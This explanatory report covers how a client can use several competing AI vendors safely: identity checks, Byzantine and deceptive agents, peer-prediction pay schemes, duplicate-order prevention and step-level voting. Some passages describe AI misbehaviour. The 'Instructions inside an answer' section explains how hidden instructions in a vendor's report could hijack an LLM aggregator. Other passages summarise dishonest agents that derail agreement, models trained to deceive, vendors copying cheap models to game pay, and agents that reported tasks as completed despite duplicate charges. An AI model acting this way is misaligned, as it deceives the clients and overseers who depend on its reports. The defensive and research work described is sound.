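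Logins and digital signatures don't solve this problem. A signature can show that the same vendor answered on Monday and Tuesday, but not that two vendors have different owners. Douceur considers testing all the names at once with a task, such as a difficult puzzle, that a single participant couldn't complete for all of them. An owner with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the client doesn't send all the puzzles at once, the owner can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

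Asking accepted vendors to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since a large enough dishonest group can vouch for any number of invented vendors. Douceur concludes that without a trusted authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Because AI vendors can rent computing power by the hour, a computational puzzle mostly measures how much they are willing to spend.

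A client can check its vendors' identities in ways that an anonymous computer network can't. It can look up owners in company registers and require each vendor, by contract, to disclose its owners, base model and subcontractors. These checks are useful but incomplete, because a register may list only a front company and a dishonest vendor may lie. Shared unusual mistakes and simultaneous outages also suggest a connection. The absence of such signs proves little, since one owner can make its vendors word their answers differently. The client can therefore often find reason to treat some vendors as one, but can rarely prove that the rest are separate.

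The client also has to decide how large f might be. Schneider says engineers typically choose this number from statistics on how often components fail. A client has no comparable statistics on dishonesty, and the number of vendors that cheat may depend on how the client pays them.

### Experiments with dishonest agents

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) tested agents on a problem like the generals', where they have to agree among themselves. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents send one another a proposal and a short justification, then vote on whether to stop. A run succeeds if, within 50 rounds, all the honest agents agree on a number that one of them started with. The agents have no reason to prefer any particular number.

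Even without dishonest agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. The overall success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Just mentioning that dishonest agents might be present lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. An ordinary program could solve this version of the task in one round by having every agent take the lowest number proposed.

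Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones running on the larger model. Even one made the group's success rate collapse. The dishonest agents mostly kept the group from finishing and rarely got it to accept an invalid result. Stronger models may do better, since these had only 8 and 14 billion parameters. The dishonest agents also all followed one strategy. A client that collects sealed answers avoids this failure because the vendors never have to agree.

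*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a far more optimistic result, in which seven agents reached the right answer even though six were malicious. The method gives more weight to agents that are more confident. One version was right on every question, but it reads a model's confidence from its internal activity, which a client can't see in opaque agents. The other version asks the agents how confident they are. When all the agents could communicate, it was right on 90% of the maths questions but only 30% of the questions about safe behaviour.

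In their preliminary tests, Zheng and colleagues used weaker models as the "malicious" agents, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. They used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. A weak model that honestly reports low confidence is much easier to ignore than an attacker, so the result doesn't contradict the theoretical limits.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (May 2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues retested the version that relies on stated confidence, using dishonest agents that always claimed to be completely certain. On a set of common-sense questions, seven fully connected agents, one of them dishonest, averaged 69.0% accuracy before they communicated and 14.3% afterwards.

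In their own method, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores whatever confidence the senders claim. It discards up to F answers that it scores below its own, where F is the number of bad neighbours it may have, then revises its answer using the rest. It repeats this for six rounds. In the same setting, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after.

The method also needs a communication network in which, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. Each agent can then discard F messages without splitting the network into isolated groups. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But each agent scores the answers itself, so a persuasive wrong answer can still get through. The dishonest agents in the experiments repeated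 answers from weaker models and did not try to be persuasive.

In Lee and colleagues' test with the strongest model, four honest agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition maths problems with three dishonest agents. Before communicating, the honest agents all solved every problem, and the dishonest agents got every problem wrong. After six rounds, the group's majority was right on 10% of problems with the confidence-based method and 93.3% with Lee and colleagues' own method. A client that took a majority vote of the seven original answers would have been right every time.

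Lee and colleagues also tested nine agents, one of them dishonest, on 30 maths problems. With their method, most of the honest agents reached the right answer on 87% to 90% of the problems, depending on the network, compared with 23% to 43% with the confidence-based method. They did not test larger groups, longer conversations or agents that use tools.

### Instructions inside an answer

All of these limits assume that a dishonest vendor can change only its own answer. If the aggregator is a language model, one vendor's answer may also affect how it treats the others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a document or a tool's description contains hidden instructions that influence the agent reading it. A vendor's report could also contain such instructions. If the aggregator follows them, one vendor can decide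 the result, however many honest vendors there are.

If the answers are short or numerical, the company can avoid this risk by comparing them with an ordinary program. For longer reports, it can have a model read each one separately and fill in a form that allows only numbers, dates and fixed choices. A program then compares the forms. An instruction hidden in one report might still make the model fill in that vendor's form incorrectly, but it wouldn't affect the other vendors' forms, and the vendor could have done the same damage by lying in its report.

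## Can payment make honest work the best choice?

A vendor paid the same for careful and careless work has a reason to be careless. It can run a cheaper model, cut the model's reasoning time or skip a contract's appendices, and a client who sees only the answer may not notice. A client can check random answers against the truth or give more work to vendors with a good record, but both methods need somebody who can tell right answers from wrong ones. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that base each vendor's pay only on how its answers relate to those of the other vendors.

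### Paying for matches

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays each of two vendors one unit when their answers match. Suppose the company sends them yes-or-no contract questions, and yes is the right answer half the time. A vendor that reads the contract carefully is right 80% of the time, and the two vendors make mistakes independently. Two careful vendors match on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions, so each earns an average of 0.68 units per question. If both always say yes without reading the contract, they match every time and each earns 1 unit per question.

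Output agreement can reward a false answer even when the other vendor is honest. Suppose that only 10% of the contracts allow an early exit. When a careful vendor finds that one does, it is right only 31% of the time, because false findings among the other 90% outnumber the correct ones. In those cases, the other vendor also says yes only 38% of the time, so the first vendor is more likely to match by reporting no. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule encourages participants to report the common answer too often. The rule is safe if a vendor's own finding is always the answer the other vendor most likely reached.

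### Paying for predictions

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the peer-prediction method in 2005. The client has to know beforehand how the vendors' answers are related. It uses one vendor's answer to estimate how likely each possible answer from the other vendor is, then pays the first vendor according to how well that forecast predicts the other's actual answer. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a true forecast earns the most on average.

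In the example with 10% early exits, a careful vendor says yes 26% of the time. The chance that the other vendor says yes rises to 38% if the first reports yes and falls to 22% if it reports no. Suppose the company uses these chances to forecast the other vendor's answer, and pays the first vendor 2 units plus the natural logarithm of the probability it forecast for the answer the other vendor actually gives. A vendor that has found a yes expects 1.33 units if it reports yes and 1.26 if it reports no, so honesty is now the better choice, provided that the other vendor is honest.

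But if both vendors always say no, they earn 1.76 units each, while two honest vendors average 1.44. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that with two participants, one yes-or-no task and no reports except the answers, any payment scheme that makes honesty stable also has a lazy pattern of answers that pays more.

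The company would also have to know the 10% and the 80% in advance. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 was the first scheme that didn't need this knowledge. It asks each participant for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% say yes and the average prediction was 20%, yes earns ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and no earns ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The predictions earn a separate score for accuracy. Someone who has found a yes should expect more yes answers than the rest of the group does, and so should expect to earn more by reporting it honestly.

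Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, object that the truth serum's guarantee needs a very large number of answers to each question, which a client with three vendors can't get. A later version works for small groups, but participants can earn the maximum payment under it by all giving the same fixed answer.

### Subtracting the agreement that laziness produces

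Dasgupta and Ghosh use several questions to tell informed agreement from blind agreement. The company picks a question that both vendors answered and pays one unit if their answers match. It then takes one other answer from each vendor, on two different questions, and subtracts a unit if those match. The vendors must not know which questions the company will use for the payment and which for the deduction.

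Two careful vendors give matching answers 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 units on average. Vendors that always say yes match every time in both cases, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Vendors that toss coins match half the time in both cases, so they earn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average.

More generally, let p and q be the two vendors' accuracies and y the share of questions to which the right answer is yes. They match on the same question with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the vendors say yes on shares a and b of the questions, they match on different questions with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Subtracting the second from the first gives

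S = 2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × y × (1 − y)

(The formula that Dasgupta and Ghosh print is half as large, because one step drops a factor of 2.) If careful work costs a vendor c per question and a unit is worth β euros, the vendor gains from working when β × S is greater than c. The company therefore needs

β > c / S

If careful reading costs €0.50 in computing, a unit must be worth more than €0.50 / 0.18, or €2.78. At €3 a unit, the careful vendor earns €0.54 per question and keeps €0.04 after paying for computing. If only 5% of the answers are yes, S falls to 0.034, and a unit must be worth more than €14.62.

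A vendor can score −1 on a single question, and it will not want to pay the client for answering. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one unit to every payment. At €3 a unit, the company would pay careful vendors €3.54 per question and lazy ones €3. It is cheaper to settle the account after several hundred questions instead, because a careful vendor's total will almost never be negative by then.

The rule needs changing when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose vendors grade the risk of each contract from 1 to 5. Careful vendors will often give neighbouring grades, which the rule counts as a mismatch, so two vendors can earn more by both reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2. The rule guarantees honesty only if one person's grade makes every other grade less likely from the next person. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition in 325,523 grades that students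 gave one another in online courses, and it held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

A remedy called correlated agreement counts two answers as a match if that pair occurs on the same question more often than it would by chance. A 2 and a 3 may then match, and vendors gain nothing by merging grades. Vendors can't earn more by coordinating than by working honestly, and they always earn less if they answer without looking at the contract. With enough questions, the client can estimate from the answers which pairs to count as matches. But the proof assumes that vendors can learn nothing about a contract except what the client wants to know.

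### The cheap shared answer

Suppose instead that both vendors send each question to the same cheap model and return its answer. If the model's answers are stable and half of them are yes, the vendors always match on the same question and match half the time on different questions. They earn 1 − 0.5, or 0.5 units, compared with 0.18 for careful work, and save the €0.50. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because vendors would earn the same 0.5 by saying yes whenever a clause had an even number of words.

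Vendors don't have to conspire, since several may pick the same popular model on their own, and those with a shared base model may collect the extra pay without intending to cheat. Once the others copy the cheap model, a vendor loses money by returning to careful work. If the cheap model is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the careful vendor, the careful vendor earns only 0.12 units.

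Even among honest vendors, the cheap model raises the price of good work. A vendor that copies the cheap model while its partner works carefully still earns 0.12 units, so careful work earns only 0.06 more. To cover the €0.50, a unit now has to be worth more than €8.33 instead of €2.78. As cheap models improve, the difference between careful work and the best cheap substitute shrinks, so the client has to pay more per unit.

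Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that no payment rule based only on reports can always make careful reading the best choice. Such a rule depends on the pattern of answers, which doesn't always reveal whether they came from careful reading. For any rule that works without advance knowledge of the answers, one can construct a case in which a signal that takes no effort produces the same pattern as careful reading. Both then earn the same pay, so every participant prefers the effortless signal. The proof shows that such cases exist for every rule of this kind, but not that every real task is one.

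They conclude that the client needs some trusted answers and, once it has them, should stop paying for agreement between vendors. For the contract questions, suppose a unit is worth €10, the company's lawyer is always right, and vendors can count words instead of working carefully. Scored against the lawyer with the same subtraction, careful work earns 0.30 units and word counting earns 0. If the company pays a flat fee for unchecked answers, careful work is worthwhile once the lawyer checks more than 17% of the questions (0.17 × 0.30 × €10 = €0.50). If the company uses the agreement rule on unchecked answers, vendors that count words together earn 0.5 units on each of those, so honest work is more profitable for the group only once the lawyer checks about 60%.

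Gao and colleagues count only the checks as a cost because the rewards they have in mind are grades or points. A company pays rewards in money, but it can still check less often by raising the stakes. At €100 a unit, the lawyer needs to check only 1.7% of the questions, and the average bonus stays the same. But the vendor would face rare, large gains and losses, and a small vendor may refuse the contract.

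### Removing the cheap answer from the score

Shnayder and colleagues reply that their scheme still works if the intended signal earns a higher score than any alternative could, because vendors then have no reason to switch. If two vendors copy different cheap models that agree on 60% of balanced questions, they earn only 0.1 units, less than the 0.18 for careful work. The condition fails in the example because both vendors copy the same model.

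*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes a payment scheme based on the fact that an expert can usually predict a novice's answer, while a novice can't predict an expert's. For example, most people asked which US state is closest to Africa guess Florida, but the right answer is Maine. Someone who knows this may still say Florida to match the others. The scheme lets participants report both their own answer and the answers less careful participants would give, and it pays more for information that is harder to get. A vendor could easily supply a cheap model's answer alongside its own. The client has to know which kinds of answer rank above others, or have enough questions to work it out.

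*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method designed to catch human workers who paste in a language model's answers. The client generates the low-effort answers itself by asking a model every question, then groups the questions by the model's answer and applies the agreement rule within each group. In the group where the model answered yes, everyone who copied it also answered yes, so their answers match as often on different questions as on the same question, and they earn nothing.

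The table applies this to the contract questions, with a cheap model that is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the careful vendors.

| What both vendors do | Ordinary score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Always say yes | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the client's cheap model | 0.50 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. When the client and the cheaters used the same model, they found that, after accounting for the client's copy, human answers were consistently more related to one another than the model's answers were. The method could therefore catch workers who copy the model on some questions and work honestly on the rest. But repeated answers from a model usually stayed somewhat related, so the method can't guarantee honesty from a worker who finds the right answer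 first and then blends it with the model's. Catching that may take a lot of checking against the truth.

The method will probably be weaker with AI vendors than with people. A careful vendor also runs a language model, so some of its answers, both right and wrong, will match those of the client's cheap model and earn no credit. The client also has to guess which cheap model its vendors would use.

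### When vendors care about more than the average

All of these schemes make honesty the best choice on average. But a vendor may care about more than the average if it receives a bonus only above a certain score, or would go bankrupt after one bad month. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues look for rules under which, for every possible score, honest work gives at least as good a chance of reaching that score as any other strategy, assuming that the other participant is honest. Any vendor that prefers more money to less would then choose honest work.

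They find that none of the existing schemes offers this without strong assumptions. When two vendors give the same answer, one such scheme, the peer truth serum, pays 1 divided by how common that answer is. In the example with 10% early exits, a match on yes pays 3.85 units and a match on no pays 1.35. Honest work earns 1.17 units on average, compared with 1.00 for always saying yes. But always saying yes earns the 3.85 on 26% of questions, compared with 10% for honest work, so a vendor that wants the best chance of the largest payment will lie.

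A lottery fixes this by converting the score into a probability of winning a fixed prize, so the vendor can gain only by raising that probability. But luck then decides most of the outcome. A careful vendor that averages 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1 wins 59% of the time, and a lazy one wins 50%. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each reduces the role of luck.

For yes-or-no questions, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues propose enforced agreement. The client fixes the number of yes answers in advance, say 50 out of 100, and if a vendor gives more, changes randomly chosen ones to no. The client then pays for answers that match the other vendor's. A vendor that always says yes has 50 answers changed at random and matches an honest partner half the time, while a careful vendor still matches on about two thirds. In their tests, this rule distinguished effort from laziness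 better than similar rules in most settings, even when the client assumed an even split between yes and no. Its guarantee is weaker for questions with more than two possible answers, and it offers no protection if both vendors copy the same cheap model.

### Scoring and training language models

Researchers have begun to use these scores to train or rank language models. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model writes answers and several judges, built on different base models, mark each answer right or wrong. For every pair of judges, the method multiplies the number of answers both marked right by the number both marked wrong, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two ways they can disagree. It does this separately for each half of a batch and multiplies the two results. A judge that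 always gives the same mark scores zero.

The judges receive no money. After each round, an algorithm makes the marks that scored well more likely, and the majority's marks guide the model that writes the answers. Chen and colleagues report accuracy more than 10% above existing methods on three sets of questions, with models of 7 billion parameters matching or beating some models of 65 billion. The method also keeps each judge close to a starting policy that they suggest should be truthful, so the scoring may not explain all of the improvement. Judges could also still score well by sharing a low-effort answer. If they all copied a source that gives each mark equally often, they would score almost eight times as much as independent judges that are each right 80% of the time.

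In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score long written answers by how much they help a small "expert" model predict other participants' answers. The model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The participant whose answer it read earns the increase in the logarithm of that probability, so doubling the probability earns ln 2, or about 0.69. A misleading answer should make the others harder to predict, and so earn less.

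Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, this method worked better than asking a model with 7 billion to judge the answers directly. In tests of detecting deception, direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while the peer scores still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the participants, so the damage from a false answer is easier to see.

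The score is much less useful in some subjects. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for a client that buys supplier reports. The method also used more computing than direct judging, roughly 20 to 80 GPU hours compared with 10 to 30.

Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver lost, but deceivers won when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller expert, honest participants usually still won, though results were mixed with three deceivers. Their proofs cover a participant that lies alone, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

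### What a contract would need

It is unclear whether any client pays competing AI vendors this way. Researchers have tried peer prediction on students, crowd workers and models they trained themselves. The results with people are mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants told the truth and one in which they settled on uninformative answers that paid well.

This kind of contract would suit the company's clause questions better than its supplier reports. It needs hundreds of similar questions with a fixed set of answers, asked in a random order that differs for each vendor. If the company pays a bonus for scores above 0.09, halfway between the scores for careful and lazy work, it learns almost nothing about a vendor from one question. Over 400 questions, if the scores on different questions are independent, a careful vendor would miss the bonus only about once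 in 200 times, and a lazy vendor with a careful partner would win it about as rarely.

The contract would have to state the formula and the size of a unit, and give the company the right to compare vendors' answers with those of cheap models it chooses and with its lawyer's rulings. It should also forbid vendors from sharing answers, though the company can't fully verify that they obey.

Vendors would want protection from careless partners. A careful vendor whose only partner guesses by coin toss earns 0, and one whose partner is right 60% of the time earns 0.06 instead of 0.18. Averaging a vendor's score over several partners reduces this risk, but vendors will still charge more to cover it.

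The company should also let a vendor contest a low score with evidence. Otherwise, a vendor that alone notices an unusual exit clause loses pay for the finding the company most needs. If the vendor quotes the clause and the lawyer confirms it, the company should pay as if the other vendors had given the same answer.

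## Why can some tasks not be run several times?

Comparing several vendors' answers assumes that they can all do the task without affecting one another. They can if the task is reading clause 14 or writing an interest function, but not if it is ordering 5,000 boxes. If vendors A, B and C each place the order correctly, the company will have bought 15,000 boxes.

### Keys that stop duplicate requests

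An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the company's delivery address is idempotent, but ordering boxes isn't, because each attempt places another order. Rewording the job as "make sure that 5,000 boxes are on order" helps if the agents work one after another, because B and C will find A's order and stop. If all three check at the same moment, each finds no order and places one.

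Online sellers can receive duplicate orders even from a single buyer. If the connection drops before the seller's reply arrives, the buyer's software can't tell whether the order went through, and it may send the order again. Some services, such as the payment company Stripe, accept an idempotency key, a unique code that the software attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service carries out the request at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way of attaching these keys to web requests, but it was still a draft in late October 2026.

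In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email and similar jobs, and deliberately made some requests fail. When a request took effect but the reply never arrived, the six strongest models repeated it only 0.5% of the time, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the check found nothing, and the same models created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Letting every service accept keys cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a client reading only the artifact would not have learned of the extra charge or email.

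The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of their first request or made up a new one for the retry. A new key makes a retry look like a new order. Sending the same task to three vendors always causes this problem, because each vendor's agent makes its own key and the seller's system correctly treats the three requests as three orders.

Giving all three vendors the same key helps only if they make the same choice. If A and B pick different sellers, neither seller has a record of the other's keys. If B asks A's seller for a different delivery date, a service that works like Stripe's rejects the request, because the key matches but the details don't. If every detail matches, B and C receive A's confirmation. The company then has three identical confirmations, which look like agreement, although only A's request had any effect.

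The company can also end up with two orders if A misses its deadline and it passes the job to B. Li proves that checking first can't rule this out if the service doesn't accept keys and nobody knows how long a delayed request may take to go through. The company should therefore withdraw A's permission to order before hiring B, although a request A has already sent may still go through.

### When one agent changes what another finds

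Suppose the cheapest approved seller has 6,000 boxes at €0.40 each. Agent A buys 5,000. Agent B finds only 1,000 left and buys from another seller at €0.43. Agent C logs in to the company's purchasing system, sees two recent orders and decides no more boxes are needed. The three results differ, even though each agent acted sensibly on what it found.

Agents can interfere with one another even when each has its own computer. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues warn of this for tasks that use shared email, cloud storage or shopping carts. If three agents each add 5,000 boxes to the company's cart before any of them pays, the first to pay buys all 15,000 and returns a single, genuine confirmation.

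Looking things up can have effects too. If a seller's website allows 100 price lookups a day and each of three agents needs 40, the last agent runs out halfway through its work. A salesperson who receives three enquiries for 5,000 boxes may think that demand is rising and quote a higher price, or may guess that the company is shopping around and quote a lower one. Either way, the company gets different quotes than a single agent would have received. Each AI vendor also learns about the company's plans.

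Schneider's replicated computers avoid these problems because they start in the same state, receive the same commands in the same order and are deterministic, meaning that the same commands always lead to the same state. If one machine's output differs from the others', that machine must be faulty. Agents that place orders meet none of these conditions, because they start at different moments in a changing market, they choose their own commands, and chance affects what they write.

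UBC's *State machine replication*, a set of lecture slides on Schneider's tutorial, notes that the clients that send commands may be non-deterministic, but the machines that carry them out must be deterministic. AI agents fit the client role well. They can suggest commands, and a simple, predictable program can carry out the one the company approves.

### Propose, vote, then act once

In this arrangement, the company lets the vendors look things up but not buy. Each vendor returns a form with the seller, quantity, price, delivery date and the time its agent saw the price. The company compares the forms, and its own program places one order with one key.

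Counting votes isn't always the best way to compare the forms. If A and B propose a seller at €0.42 and C finds an approved seller at €0.40, the company can check C's price with a single lookup. If the price is correct, the company should follow C.

The main weakness is the delay between the proposal and the purchase. Suppose each seller changes its price at random, once every four hours on average, and waiting for the slowest vendor and comparing the answers takes 40 minutes. By then, there is a 15% chance that a particular price has changed and a 39% chance that at least one of three sellers has changed its price. The vote therefore approves an order based on prices from 40 minutes earlier. Another vote would take another 40 minutes and leave the same risk.

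The company can have the vendors agree on conditions as well as on an order. For example, the program may buy from the chosen seller only if the price is still at most €0.41, 5,000 boxes are in stock and delivery is possible by Friday. Otherwise it stops and asks a person. Ideally, the seller's system checks the conditions as it accepts the order, because the price could change between a separate check and the purchase. But conditions protect only against changes that somebody thought of. In this example, the program would still buy the boxes if another seller had just cut its price, or if the company's sales team had cancelled the promotion that needed them.

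*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often outdated plans cause conflicts. In one test, four simulated agents read the same retail orders, paused to plan and then tried either to cancel an order or to change its address. Locking an order only during each read or write left about 4.9 conflicts per run, such as a cancelled order with a newly changed address. That was almost as many as with no protection, because another agent could still change the order during the pause. Before finishing, the Atomix system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed, and if so makes the agent start again. It had no conflicts in 100 runs.

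A plan can also miss difficulties that appear only during the purchase, such as a minimum order or a form that requires a tax number. If each action depends on the result of the last, the vendors can't propose everything at once. For example, they can't book a truck until the seller confirms a collection time.

### Running each agent in a copy

If a task changes only things the company controls, each agent can work on its own copy of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each run started from the same state on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). One model described what each run had changed, and another compared the descriptions and chose a run. On 361 everyday computer tasks, a single GPT-5 agent succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, and choosing among ten runs raised this to 69.9%. With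 ten runs split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate was 72.6%, about the same as people's.

Copying a whole computer for every agent can be slow. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system that instead gives each agent a branch, a copy that stores only the files the agent changes. Creating a branch takes the same time no matter how many files there are. Committing a branch makes its changes permanent and invalidates the others. This suits a client that wants the first finished result, but a client that wants to compare results has to stop every branch from committing until the comparison is done.

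The company can copy its own files and databases, but not its suppliers' systems. A practice version of a seller's website would show made-up stock and out-of-date prices. Similarly, the set of 361 tasks leaves out eight that need a Google Drive login, because the copied environment doesn't provide one. Copies also help only if vendors use them, so the company has to give each outside agent its own copy and block its access to the real system.

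### Undoing the extra orders

The company could let all three agents buy, keep the best order and cancel the others. Database engineers have studied this approach since *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed it for long operations that would otherwise block other users. A saga splits a long operation into a sequence of short ones, so that other work can run between them. If they don't all succeed, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the ones that have already finished.

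*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps while it plans the work, then runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent reverses them. If a model writes a wrong compensating step, the client may not find out until it needs that step.

Cancelling also costs money. An order for 5,000 boxes at €0.40 each costs €2,000. If sellers charge 5% to cancel, cancelling two orders costs €200, which is more than the €100 the company gains if the comparison saves it €0.02 a box. Undoing the extra requests is much cheaper if sellers offer free 24-hour holds, because each agent can reserve boxes and the company can confirm one reservation. Even then, a seller may turn away another customer while it holds the extra boxes.

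A cancelled order still differs from an order that nobody placed, so Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate. Some actions have no compensating step. The company can send a correction after an email, but it can't make the recipient forget the original.

### Holding actions back

Newer agent systems try to prevent such effects rather than repair them. They borrow the transaction from databases, in which either all of a group of changes take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole series of steps and makes the changes permanent only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise the system rolls the changes back, or compensates for those it can't discard.

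Atomix handles actions differently depending on whether they can be delayed or undone. It carries out reversible actions, such as refundable reservations, immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It delays local changes that it can hold in temporary storage. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the task commits. If several agents work on the same job, the client commits the branch it chooses and aborts the rest.

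Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on emails that should not have been sent, for example because the agent's branch had lost to another or a later step had failed. The table shows how many of 500 such emails each method let through.

| Method | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong category | 300 |
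| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero but needed more code for each tool. The fourth row shows that the protection depends on a developer labelling each tool correctly.

In a harder test, agents handled 30 customer-service tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted effects. Most of the alternatives completed between 0% and 7%, although restarting from checkpoints did about as well, at 53%. The failure rate was deliberately extreme, so the results can be used to compare the methods but not to predict how they would do in normal use.

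*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. Before it commits, it checks the whole task against the user's current wishes, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. Cordon stopped all 45 test workflows that would have broken a rule, for example by leaking a password or deleting many files, while a set of existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon targets, which favours their system. Rolling back local changes took about 4 milliseconds, but Cordon can't take back a message once it has left the outbox.

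An outbox would suit the company's order. The company can give all three vendors an ordering tool that stores each order and replies that it is in the queue. The company then releases one order and deletes the others. The tool can't return a real order number, so the agents can't complete any later step that needs one. The outbox also doesn't stop a vendor's agent from ordering directly on the seller's website, so the company has to avoid sharing its purchasing passwords with the vendors.

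An outbox cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions at different companies either both happen or both don't. If the order goes through and the truck company then rejects the booking, the buyer has boxes but no truck. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that only the outside services could solve this problem, by supporting a shared commit procedure.

### Voting on every step

An agent has many chances to make a mistake in a long task. Patel and colleagues calculate that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error only 36.6% of the time. If three vendors' agents with this accuracy each do the whole task independently, at least two finish without an error only 30% of the time, so a majority vote on the finished work does worse than a single agent.

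Now suppose the company takes a vote after each step, and all three vendors continue from the winning result. A majority is wrong on about 3 steps in 10,000, so the whole task succeeds 97% of the time. The vendors do the same amount of work in both cases, but step-by-step voting removes a single vendor's mistake before the next step builds on it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with a system called MAKER. It collects answers to each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose an agent is right with probability p and always picks the same wrong answer when it errs. Every sequence of votes that puts the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The sequence that favours the right answer is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely, because it has k more right votes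 than wrong ones. The chance of getting all s steps right is therefore:

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

The table applies the formula to agents that are right 99% of the time and err independently.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 36.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.1 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

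Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong result 99 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer.

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out a long solution in one go usually make a mistake within a few hundred moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes such failures to many small random errors rather than a breakdown in reasoning. Voting corrects random errors better than other kinds.

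For every move, MAKER gave a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini the current position, the last move and a complete strategy. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and MAKER accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and it made every move correctly.

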